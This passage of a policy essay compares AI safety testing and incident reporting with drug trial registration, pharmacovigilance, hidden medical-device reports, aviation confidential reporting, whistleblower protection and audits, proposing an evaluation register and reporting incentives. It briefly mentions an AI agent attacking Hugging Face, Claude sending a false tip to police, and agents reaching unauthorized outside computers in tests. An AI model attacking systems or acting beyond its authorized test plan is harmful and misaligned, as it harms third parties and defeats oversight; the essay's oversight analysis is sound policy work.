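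It is also unclear which AI tests would count as trials. A drug trial has a start date, a list of patients and usually several hospitals, so many people outside the company know that it took place. An AI safety test may be a script that an engineer runs 50 times in a morning. A register of AI evaluations that included every run would fill up with debugging, but if it included only final runs, the developer would decide which run was final. The register could instead include any test that a developer relies on for a release decision or a public claim, although it would then miss tests that the developer ran and ignored.

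Once an AI model is public, outsiders can often repeat a missing test in days, while repeating an old antidepressant trial would take years and hundreds of patients. This doesn't help with secret tests or unreleased models.

Two lessons hold despite these differences. First, someone needs a list of the tests that were run, because neither careful reading nor statistical checks on the antidepressant articles could reliably reveal the missing trials. Second, people outside the regulator need access to the full results. The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials when it approved the drugs, but doctors were choosing treatments based on journals in which almost every trial looked like a success. Turner and colleagues could correct the record because they could obtain the FDA's reviews, using freedom-of-information requests for the eight older drugs. New York and Illinois have exempted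 AI developers' incident reports from such requests, so researchers making the same comparison there would need to get the information another way.

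## What drug safety monitoring showed about missing harm reports

Even if drug companies published every trial in full, doctors would still learn about some side effects only after a drug went on sale. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approving them, a practice known as pharmacovigilance. It depends heavily on people reporting harms, and researchers have measured how often harms go unreported.

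### From a side effect to a signal

Much of the evidence begins with a spontaneous report, an unsolicited report that a drug, device or system may have caused harm. In the United States, doctors and patients can choose whether to report a suspected side effect to the FDA or the manufacturer, but the manufacturer must pass on the reports it receives. If a reaction is serious and missing from the drug's label, the manufacturer must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning about it. It sends less urgent cases in periodic batches.

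*"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, by two FDA officials (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022), lists the four things that oblige a company to prepare a report: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a bad reaction and a suspect product. The information can come from any source, even an unpublished paper. With a spontaneous report, the company doesn't get to decide first whether its drug caused the reaction, so it has much less discretion than an AI developer has under California's SB 53.

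The FDA receives nearly two million adverse event reports about drugs a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. Most reports therefore pass through the company that sells the drug, even when a doctor or patient noticed the harm. In March 2026 the agency began moving its separate databases into a single Adverse Event Monitoring System, but the move doesn't change what companies must submit, according to Morgan Lewis's *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

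Analysts search the reports for signals, which are patterns suggesting that a drug may cause a particular harm. A signal is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Staff then read the individual reports to check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug and whether something else could explain it. Ball and Dal Pan write that this step still relies mainly on expert judgment. The FDA publishes the signals it is investigating on a page called *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

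### How publicity creates a signal and silence hides one

A raw count of reports is hard to interpret because a popular drug will collect many reports even if it is very safe. The proportional reporting ratio avoids this problem because it shows whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

Suppose patients taking drug A suffer 200 liver injuries and 9,800 other harms, while patients taking all other drugs suffer 20,000 liver injuries and 980,000 other harms. Liver injuries are 2% of the harms in both groups, so drug A is not unusual. If people report 10% of every kind of harm, the database contains these reports:

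| | Liver injuries | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The ratio is

(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 100,000) = 1.0

In 2001 the British researchers Evans, Waller and Davis proposed treating a result as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, a standard test for chance, is at least 4. Drug A's ratio is well below 2.

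The next table varies the reporting probability, first for drug A and then for drug B, which actually causes three times as many liver injuries. Reports about all other drugs stay the same.

| Situation | Liver reports | Other reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: people report 10% of all harms | 20 | 980 | 1.0 |
| Drug A: after a news story, people report 30% of liver injuries | 60 | 980 | 2.9 |
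| Drug A: people report 30% of all harms | 60 | 2,940 | 1.0 |
| Drug B: people report 10% of all harms | 60 | 980 | 2.9 |
| Drug B: doctors don't suspect the drug and report 3% of liver injuries | 18 | 980 | 0.9 |
| Drug B: a news story about rashes brings in 2,000 extra rash reports | 60 | 2,980 | 1.0 |

The news story about drug A's liver injuries creates a signal even though the drug has caused no additional harm. The chi-squared statistic is about 73, far above the limit of 4, because the test can only rule out chance, and the extra reports came from publicity. An analyst would see exactly the same numbers for drug B, which is dangerous. Drug B's signal disappears if doctors don't connect the drug with liver injury, or if publicity about a different side effect brings in so many reports that the liver reports no longer stand out.

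The method does correct for differences in overall reporting rates. If people report all of drug A's harms three times as often, the ratio stays the same, so a company doesn't look worse than its competitors just because it has a good complaints line. Calculating the ratio also doesn't require sales figures, so a regulator could use it to compare complaints about AI products even if developers kept their usage data secret. For example, it could check whether self-harm makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one chatbot. But a single widely publicized lawsuit could also increase that share.

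### How many harms go unreported

Researchers can't directly count reports that were never sent. They can instead monitor patients in a hospital or general practice for drug reactions, then check how many of those reactions were reported to the regulator.

Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of how often adverse drug reactions go unreported. According to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*, 94% of reactions went unreported in the median study, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious or severe reactions didn't seem to be reported more often, since the median unreported share for them was 95%.

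The median is not a reliable correction for individual drugs. At the median, 6% of harms reach the regulator, so the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. But the multiplier is less than 6 if 82% of harms go unreported, and 50 if 98% do. A regulator that applied 17 to every drug could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, and for half of the studies the error would be at least that large.

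The fuller counts also have errors. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, they included suspected and expected reactions as well as known ones, so some of the missing reports may concern harms that the drug didn't cause. But hospital monitoring will also miss reactions that nobody recognizes or that start after the patient goes home.

Reporting also varies widely for similar harms. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening drug reaction in which skin peels away over much of the body. It would be hard to overlook, yet Canada's national program received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. At one Australian center, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. The Australian figure covers a wider group of reactions at a single center, but the gap is still very large. Someone recognized the harm in both countries, so the difference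 probably has more to do with who was expected to report it.

Later work suggests less underreporting in the United States. Alatawi and Hansen estimated that the FDA's database contained 20% to 33% of the minimum number of serious events they expected. Because they compared the reports with a minimum, the true share could be lower.

Harms involving medical devices also go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered a harm involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. If the surveys behind the two figures are comparable, most of those who had encountered a harm had never reported one.

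### Reports that arrive late

American device manufacturers must by law report, usually within 30 days, after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) checked compliance in 4.4 million reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer learned of the event with the date the report arrived.

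Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Everhart and colleagues therefore conclude that nearly a third of reports were "not demonstrably submitted" by the deadline. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, counts more than 1.2 million reports as late, but about 685,000 of those have no usable date, so about 600,000 are known to be late.

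The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of reports about the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones. A regulator looking at the most recent months would therefore have the least complete data on the highest-risk devices.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that they came from a review of 2 million old service records after a March 2020 inspection, not from customer complaints it had held back. If so, some of the harms were already in the company's files, recorded as repair jobs, and a company can look worse in this study because it searched its old records, as Anthropic did with its old test logs.

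The study can measure delay only for reports that eventually arrived, so a manufacturer that never filed any would have no late reports. Manufacturers also supply the date they learned of each event, and BMJ Group notes that they may misreport it.

### The hidden stapler reports

The manufacturer reported many of the problems with surgical staplers to the FDA, but doctors couldn't see the reports. Surgeons use staplers to cut and seal tissue inside the body, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a large blood vessel.

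After a stapler jammed during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* later explained that the FDA had let some manufacturers send certain reports to an internal database, under a program called alternative summary reporting. For 2016, the public database held 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the internal one held nearly 10,000.

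Those two numbers somewhat exaggerate the gap, because manufacturers filed many similar problems publicly under "staples" instead of "staplers". According to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, more than 56,000 of the nearly 110,000 combined reports from 2011 to 2018 had been hidden. Most of the hidden reports seem to have been malfunctions that caused no serious injury. The combined total includes 98,404 malfunctions and 11,181 serious injuries, according to ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*, and the FDA had already counted more than 9,000 serious injuries in individual reports. The public record therefore mainly lacked reports of near misses, which could have warned surgeons before a patient was hurt.

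The program began as a sensible way to reduce repetitive work. About 15 staff members were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them almost identical, according to Larry Kessler, a former FDA official. Letting companies send a spreadsheet of familiar problems every quarter freed the reviewers to look for new ones. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, described the events as "well-known and well-established risks" in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. The agency knew these risks well, but the surgeons did not. Even Robert Califf, who led the FDA from 2016 to 2017, told reporters he had never heard of the program.

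The exemption also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, the market leader, used it for staplers, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it did not. A hospital comparing the two brands in the public database would have seen only part of Medtronic's record but a fuller record for Ethicon. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out the public reports and show them to doctors.

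Medtronic reported 1,000 injuries and malfunctions involving staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption ended. Someone who didn't know about the exemption might have thought the staples had become eleven times as dangerous.

Summary reports can mislead even when they are public. Under another exemption, makers of pelvic mesh could file one injury report with a spreadsheet attached. One such spreadsheet listed 1,175 patients, but anyone counting reports would have counted them as one injury.

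The FDA ended alternative summary reporting in June 2019 and released data on 5.7 million incidents. The incidents included 176 deaths, 59 of which should never have been in the hidden database, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. A replacement program still lets companies summarize malfunctions for more than 5,600 types of device, but the summaries are public and can't include deaths or serious injuries.

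Surgical staplers had been in the FDA's lowest-risk class, along with tongue depressors. In October 2021 the agency moved staplers for internal use to a higher class and made new ones subject to its review before sale. Its order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), notes that the evidence for such a change must be publicly available. The hidden reports may therefore have been harder for the FDA itself to use. States that plan to publish only yearly totals of AI incidents could have a similar problem if they later need to justify a stricter rule.

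### Searching for harms instead of waiting

Better reporting rules can't help much if nobody suspects that the product caused the harm. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose 65-year-old patient had one would have had little reason to blame a painkiller.

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to develop active surveillance, which means searching records for harms instead of waiting for someone to report them. The resulting system, Sentinel, uses the records that insurers and health systems already keep of prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays. Each organization converts its data to a common format, so that a prescription or a stroke is recorded the same way everywhere. The FDA sends out a query, and each organization runs it on its own computers and returns summary results, so patients' full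 records don't have to leave the organization.

These records show who filled a prescription and when, so the FDA can use the number of people taking a drug as a denominator. They also provide a comparison group, usually patients who started a different drug for the same condition. Suppose 300 of 100,000 new users of one painkiller have a heart attack within a year, compared with 200 of 100,000 new users of another. The first drug's rate is 1.5 times as high, but no single doctor would notice the extra 100 cases.

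Active surveillance can also show that a signal is misleading. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received a surge of reports of serious bleeding. The older drug, warfarin, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and had less reason to report it. In 2013, Southworth, Reichman and Unger of the FDA described a comparison using Sentinel's pilot version, which found that bleeding in the brain or gut was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran.

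That comparison was quick and didn't fully adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients matched the two groups more closely. It also found less bleeding in the brain on dabigatran, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The first search of the records had missed this increase in gut bleeding, although the spontaneous reports had still given a false impression of the overall danger.

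Sentinel works poorly for harms that don't lead to a medical visit, and for drugs that people buy without a prescription. It can lose track of patients who change insurers before a slow-developing harm appears. Analysts also usually have to decide which harm to look for. Ball and Dal Pan expect individual reports to remain important as an early warning, especially of rare events, because a doctor can describe something that no analyst thought to search for.

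For devices, the records also have to identify the product. A hospital bill may show that a surgeon used a stapler without showing which company made it. Shuren wrote that national device surveillance would be impossible without the unique codes that manufacturers now put on device labels.

### What AI developers' logs can and can't show

An AI developer's logs resemble health records in some useful ways. They can show what a user asked, what the model answered, when, and which version answered. A regulator could copy Sentinel's design by agreeing on a common format with several developers, sending each the same query and collecting only the counts. It might ask how often each model gave a dose above the safe maximum, per million questions about medicines. If a developer introduces a new version to randomly chosen users first, comparing the two versions could give better evidence than Sentinel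 gets from prescriptions, because patients don't receive their drugs at random.

The searches would need careful checking. Suppose dangerous medical advice appears in one in a million conversations, or 1,000 out of a billion. An automated filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about a million conversations, of which only 900 are real cases. A developer would look terrible if it published the number of flagged conversations, but if it reviewed only a few hundred of them, it could find no real cases and truthfully report that.

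The larger difficulty is that a developer's logs usually end before any harm occurs. A developer can see that its chatbot recommended a dose, but not whether the user took it and went to the hospital. If that happened, the hospital would record the overdose but probably not the chatbot's involvement. Suppose 30% of patients ask a chatbot about their medicines, and 2% of them take a wrong dose, compared with 1% of everyone else. The hospital would see a rate of 1.3% across all its patients, but couldn't tell that chatbot users had twice the risk. Linking the developer's logs to hospital records would solve this, but it would also connect people's private conversations with their medical histories.

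Some victims, such as job applicants whom an algorithm rejects, never use the product, so they have no conversations in any log. Developers also have no logs of open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Another difference from Sentinel is that the organizations holding the health records don't make the drugs, whereas an AI developer would be searching its own logs for evidence against its product. A regulator would have to write the queries and be able to check that the developer ran them on all the data.

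A cheaper method is to follow a sample of users. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who worked for a Mexican drug company, compared reactions per 10,000 daily doses in the company's spontaneous reports with those in an active study (*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, 2022). An AI developer could contact 10,000 randomly chosen users a month after they asked for medical advice and ask what happened. If 20 described a harm and the complaints system had received one complaint per 10,000 such users, the probability of a harm being reported would be about 5%. People who had a bad experience might be more willing to answer, but even a rough estimate would be better than a guess. Researchers can also use the overlap between separate lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on none of them.

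### Proposals for AI

Most published proposals start with reports, partly because they are cheap. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend initially requiring companies to report only narrowly defined, severe events, and letting people report lesser harms voluntarily. They argue that licensing, audits and active monitoring need money up front, which agencies may not have. They also warn that broad or vague duties can overwhelm an agency with poor data.

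*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with a channel for the public and journalists. It points out that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. It also suggests exploring automatic data collection, which could capture some incidents that nobody reports.

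The drug evidence suggests that voluntary reports would help discover new kinds of AI harm but would be a poor guide to how common they are. It also suggests requiring developers to forward complaints about a short list of serious harms, a duty that neither proposal makes central. Drug companies have to pass on the complaints they receive, but AI developers don't have to pass on most of theirs. The requirement would give regulators reports that customers have already written.

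Reporting forms would also have to record that AI was involved. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019 carried product codes for software that is itself a medical device. The number may be low because that software was very safe or little used, but it also leaves out other software-related harms. A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, classified reports with a scheme that puts problems with ordinary programs and AI systems in one category. Even a correct report that an AI system missed a tumor could therefore end up in the same category as a report of a frozen screen.

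## Reporting rules that leave less room for choice

Drug companies must tell the FDA about the trials behind an application before running them, and must pass on the complaints they receive. AI developers mostly decide which tests to mention and which events to report. Lawmakers could take away some of those decisions, though developers can find ways around any rule, and every rule has drawbacks.

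### A register of evaluations

A register of evaluations would give outsiders a list of the tests a developer ran. Before each test, the developer would have to record the model version, the measure, the comparison and the number of runs. Afterward, it would have to file every result, confidentially if publication would be dangerous.

*Evaluation Cards* includes a question about whether a test's builders first published a timestamped plan with their criteria for choosing and excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require pre-registration, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. But journal and conference rules wouldn't apply to a system card that a developer publishes on its own website. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for describing chemical and biological tests in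 developers' reports. Such a standard can improve how developers describe the tests they report, but it can't reveal the tests they leave out.

Researchers can commit to a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the problem of researchers adjusting a language model's settings until they get the result they want. The paper's team first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the datasets, the configurations and the rules for excluding answers. They then tested six models that came out later, so they couldn't have fitted the plan to those models' results. They treated only the test of the first new model as confirmatory and the other five as exploratory.

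A developer could file its testing plan before it finishes training a model. It could still try the test on unfinished versions, but it couldn't choose the measure after seeing the final scores.

Not everyone needs to see everything in the register. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest giving details of training and usage only to governments. Independent experts, and other developers that contribute their own safety results and incidents, would also see those kinds of information. The register could add a public entry for each test, giving its subject, its date and whether the developer had filed the results. Outsiders could then notice a missing result even if the details of the test were secret.

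### An example entry

This invented entry is for a test of whether a new model can break into computer networks.

| Field | Filed before the test | Filed afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 14, with safeguards off | Version 14 (the company released version 16) |
| Measure | Tasks solved at least once in 10 attempts, out of 40 | 9 |
| Comparison | The company's previous model, with the same tools and time limit | 5 |
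| Number of runs | 400 for each model | 412 for the new model, including 12 repeats after network failures; 400 for the old one |
| Decision rule | Stricter safeguards if the new model solves 8 or more tasks | Threshold reached |
| Earlier runs of this test | Version 9 only | No others |
| Access | Scores and counts public, tasks for the regulator only | No change |

Suppose 36 of the new model's 400 planned attempts succeeded. The developer could truthfully state in its system card that the model succeeds in 9% of attempts. But the register would show that the developer had planned to count tasks solved within ten attempts, and that the model solved 9 of the 40 tasks (22.5%), enough to trigger stricter safeguards. The regulator could also ask for a new test of version 16, the one people are using. The register entry wouldn't prove that the new model is better at hacking than the old one,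 since chance could easily explain the difference between 9 solved tasks and 5.

An entry for a benefit study would have the same fields. A company testing an AI tutor would state which exam it will use, how long the trial will run, and whether the comparison classes will also get tablets.

### Ways around the register

A developer could cheat most easily by running the test privately and registering it only after getting a good score. To make this harder, the developer's software could automatically count every earlier run of the same test, including runs on other versions of the model. The register would then show debugging runs as a total instead of as separate entries. A developer could still alter the test slightly and call it new.

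Developers could also change the plan partway through, often for good reasons. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), which proposes registering evaluations in advance, logged 147 amendments to its own work. It also kept every negative result, and its researchers stopped and redid four defective launches. Banning amendments would therefore punish careful researchers. But few readers would go through 147 of them, so developers should flag any change to the main measure or the decision rule and state whether they had already seen results when they made it.

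Developers can also test less. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the assessments have no minimum standard, it has an incentive to skip them or do them badly. The register would therefore need a list of subjects that every large developer must test. The list would soon be out of date, so an agency would need the power to revise it.

A developer might register a test and never file the result, as many sponsors of drug trials did when the FDA imposed no fines. An agency could discourage this without fines by ignoring unregistered or incomplete evidence when a company asks it for a waiver or a looser rule. Medical journals used similar leverage when they refused to publish unregistered trials. This approach wouldn't work on a company that wants nothing from the agency.

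A large company could handle the paperwork. If each entry takes three hours and a developer relies on 60 tests for a release, the entries would take 180 hours, or about a month of one person's time. That could be a burden for a university laboratory, which is a reason to limit the duty to large developers. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and others that periodic reporting avoids the incentive to rush assessments before a release. Developers could file the results they use to justify a release when the release happens, and file the rest every three months.

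### Near misses, internal tests and old logs

A register can't capture harms that happen outside planned tests. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a nonprofit that studies AI policy, contains seven recommendations for reporting and investigating such harms. The table covers four of them, and only its first column comes from GovAI.

| Recommendation | Selection it would reduce | How a developer could evade it | Main cost |
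|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials see harm but not the warnings before it | Decide that the event was never dangerous | Many trivial reports |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Incidents with unreleased models go missing | Describe the event as an expected test result | Risk of leaking details of unreleased models |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Nobody can find an old incident after its logs are gone | Avoid recording the data at all | Storage and users' privacy |
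| Try out safe harbors | Companies hide incidents to avoid penalties | Report small incidents and hide the worst | Some companies escape a deserved penalty |

GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents, follow-up on repairs, and more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it. Tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

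Near misses are useful because they are common. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses can outnumber harms by 300 to 1. Suppose AI agents cause one serious harm and 300 near misses a year, and developers report 10% of the near misses. If the agents became twice as dangerous, officials would see two harms instead of one, which could easily be chance. They would also see about 60 near misses instead of 30, which would be much harder to explain by chance. This comparison would be unreliable if developers had also started to report a larger share of near misses.

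Companies can exploit vague definitions. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that told federal investigators a problem wasn't a safety defect, though one of them later recalled cars for it. Some states' data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1%.

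Arnold and Llerena suggest making developers report information that is unexpected, points to advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or reveals a safety or security failure. This fits the purpose of reporting, but the developer would decide what counted as unexpected. A rule based on observable events would leave it less discretion. For example, the rule could require a report whenever an agent reaches an outside computer that the test plan didn't authorize. If the plan were already in the register, the developer couldn't claim afterward that it had expected the agent to do this.

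The first report could be a short notice, with details to follow, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents. The later report should state how many similar runs the developer had done, so officials can estimate a rate. Kolt and colleagues also say governments should receive usage statistics.

How long companies keep their logs also matters. Anthropic took two months to find and report the false tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have found the tip. Logs of internal tests contain few private conversations with customers, so a law could require developers to keep these logs for a year or more and set a shorter period for customers' chats.

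### When it pays to report

If the chance of discovery is 20% and the only cost of being caught is SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a purely self-interested company will report an incident only if reporting costs less than $200,000. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill would have raised that limit to $2 million.

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how an agency can encourage reporting without weakening the incentive to prevent harm. A company that reports itself pays a slightly smaller penalty than it would pay, on average, if it stayed silent.

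Suppose 100 incidents occur, and the agency would discover 20 of them on its own and fine the company responsible $1 million for each. Staying silent then costs a company $200,000 per incident on average. If the agency instead charges $190,000 for each incident a company reports, every company does better by reporting. The agency learns of 100 incidents instead of 20, and total fines fall only from $20 million to $19 million, so companies have almost as much reason to avoid incidents as before. The agency also saves the cost of investigating companies that report.

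If the agency charged no fine, it would learn of the same 100 incidents, but companies would pay nothing for causing them. Complete immunity therefore makes more sense for near misses than for harm to others. Any discount should end once an outsider has discovered the company's role, or companies would wait to see whether anyone caught them before reporting.

The calculation changes if a company would also lose $5 million in lawsuits whether it reported an incident or got caught. Silence would then carry a 20% chance of losing $6 million, the lawsuits plus a $1 million fine, for an average cost of $1.2 million. Reporting would cost $5 million even without a fine. To make reporting worthwhile, the agency would need to raise the fine for silence above $20 million or the chance of discovery above 83%. Independent audits are one way to raise that chance.

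*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a liability safe harbor, which would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system. Depending on its wording, the safe harbor could prevent victims from getting compensation. A narrower law could bar people from using the report itself in court but let them sue with evidence from elsewhere. This would protect companies less, since victims can learn from a report what evidence to look for.

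The same proposal includes a deposit that developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. Withholding a deposit is easier than collecting a fine, but the agency would still need a good chance of discovering when a company left something out of its reports.

### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation offers limited immunity to people who report safety problems. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish people. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

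According to Wei and Heim, people trust the system partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. They argue that one system rarely works well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because the two goals call for different designs. The table summarizes the usual choices.

| | Holding companies responsible | Learning from failures |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Severe harm | Near misses and hazards, as well as harm |
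| Duty to report | Compulsory | Usually voluntary |
| Who receives reports | A regulator | Often an agency that can't punish anyone |
| Reporter's identity | Usually known to the agency | Confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Investigation and possible penalties | Shared lessons, without identifying details |

A government could make reports of serious AI incidents compulsory and run a separate confidential channel for near misses, but that channel might not get many reports. American railroads copied the aviation system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim add that competition between AI developers may discourage sharing, and that the AI industry has almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programs.

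Even a successful confidential reporting system can't measure how often something goes wrong, because the chance that a problem gets reported is unknown and varies. A pilot who thinks an air traffic controller saw a mistake has more reason to seek protection by reporting it than one who thinks nobody noticed.

A study that Wei and Heim cite found that the FAA's systems captured about 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. AI regulators could also collect reports from several sources. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the seller or service provider, while only 10% had told a government agency.

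### Employees who know what is missing

A pilot can report a mistake without waiting for the airline to decide whether it matters. Employees at AI companies could do the same for incidents their company omits, if they felt safe enough.

They could also change the company's calculation about whether to report. Suppose ten employees know about an unreported incident, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 40%. If they see a colleague fired and each person's chance falls to 2.5%, the chance that at least one tells falls to 22%. With a $1 million penalty, the most the company would find it worth spending on a report falls from about $400,000 to $220,000. Real employees influence one another, so the drop could be larger or smaller.

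According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. On the newspaper's reading, the law protects those employees when they report harm that has already happened, a predicted catastrophe or a violation of the law, so an engineer who notices a smaller near miss may have no protection. Federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads also cover contractors, and they protect people who report hazards before anyone gets hurt.

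New York relies on its existing law, which protects AI company employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Employees don't have to predict a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines.

Companies worry that broad whistleblower protection would encourage leaks of trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that protecting too many people could let some of them use the law unfairly against companies. But employees can also face large risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. The Public Press reports that SB 53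 protects salary and benefits but doesn't mention companies taking back shares.

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

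The three researchers OpenAI fired say they never gave its confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

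The public evidence can't settle this dispute, because neither side has shown exactly what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have had a legitimate confidentiality rule and enforced it for the reason it gave. The firings could still make other employees less willing to talk, since they have to guess which disclosures the company forbids.

The law probably wouldn't have protected the three researchers in either case. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says California law generally protects disclosures made to the government or inside the company, but not those made to private groups or the press (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thinks the law probably shouldn't cover disclosures to outside safety groups.

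Employees may know things that their company leaves out even when it answers Congress. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the firings. Citing the *New York Times*, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to their letter, OpenAI didn't mention those warnings when it replied on August 31 to an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers.

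Lawmakers could protect employees who speak to state-approved evaluators, if the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential. This would cover an engineer who gives an approved evaluator a test result that the company left out of its report, but not one who sends it to a friend. A company could respond by telling fewer employees about its worst results, which would make it harder for its staff to fix the problems.

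## Independent checks on what developers report

An employee can reveal a missing result only if the company let that employee see it. An outside auditor could look for missing results, but a company that hires its own auditor can pick one that doesn't look very hard. Researchers measured how much this choice matters in an experiment on factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor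 who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

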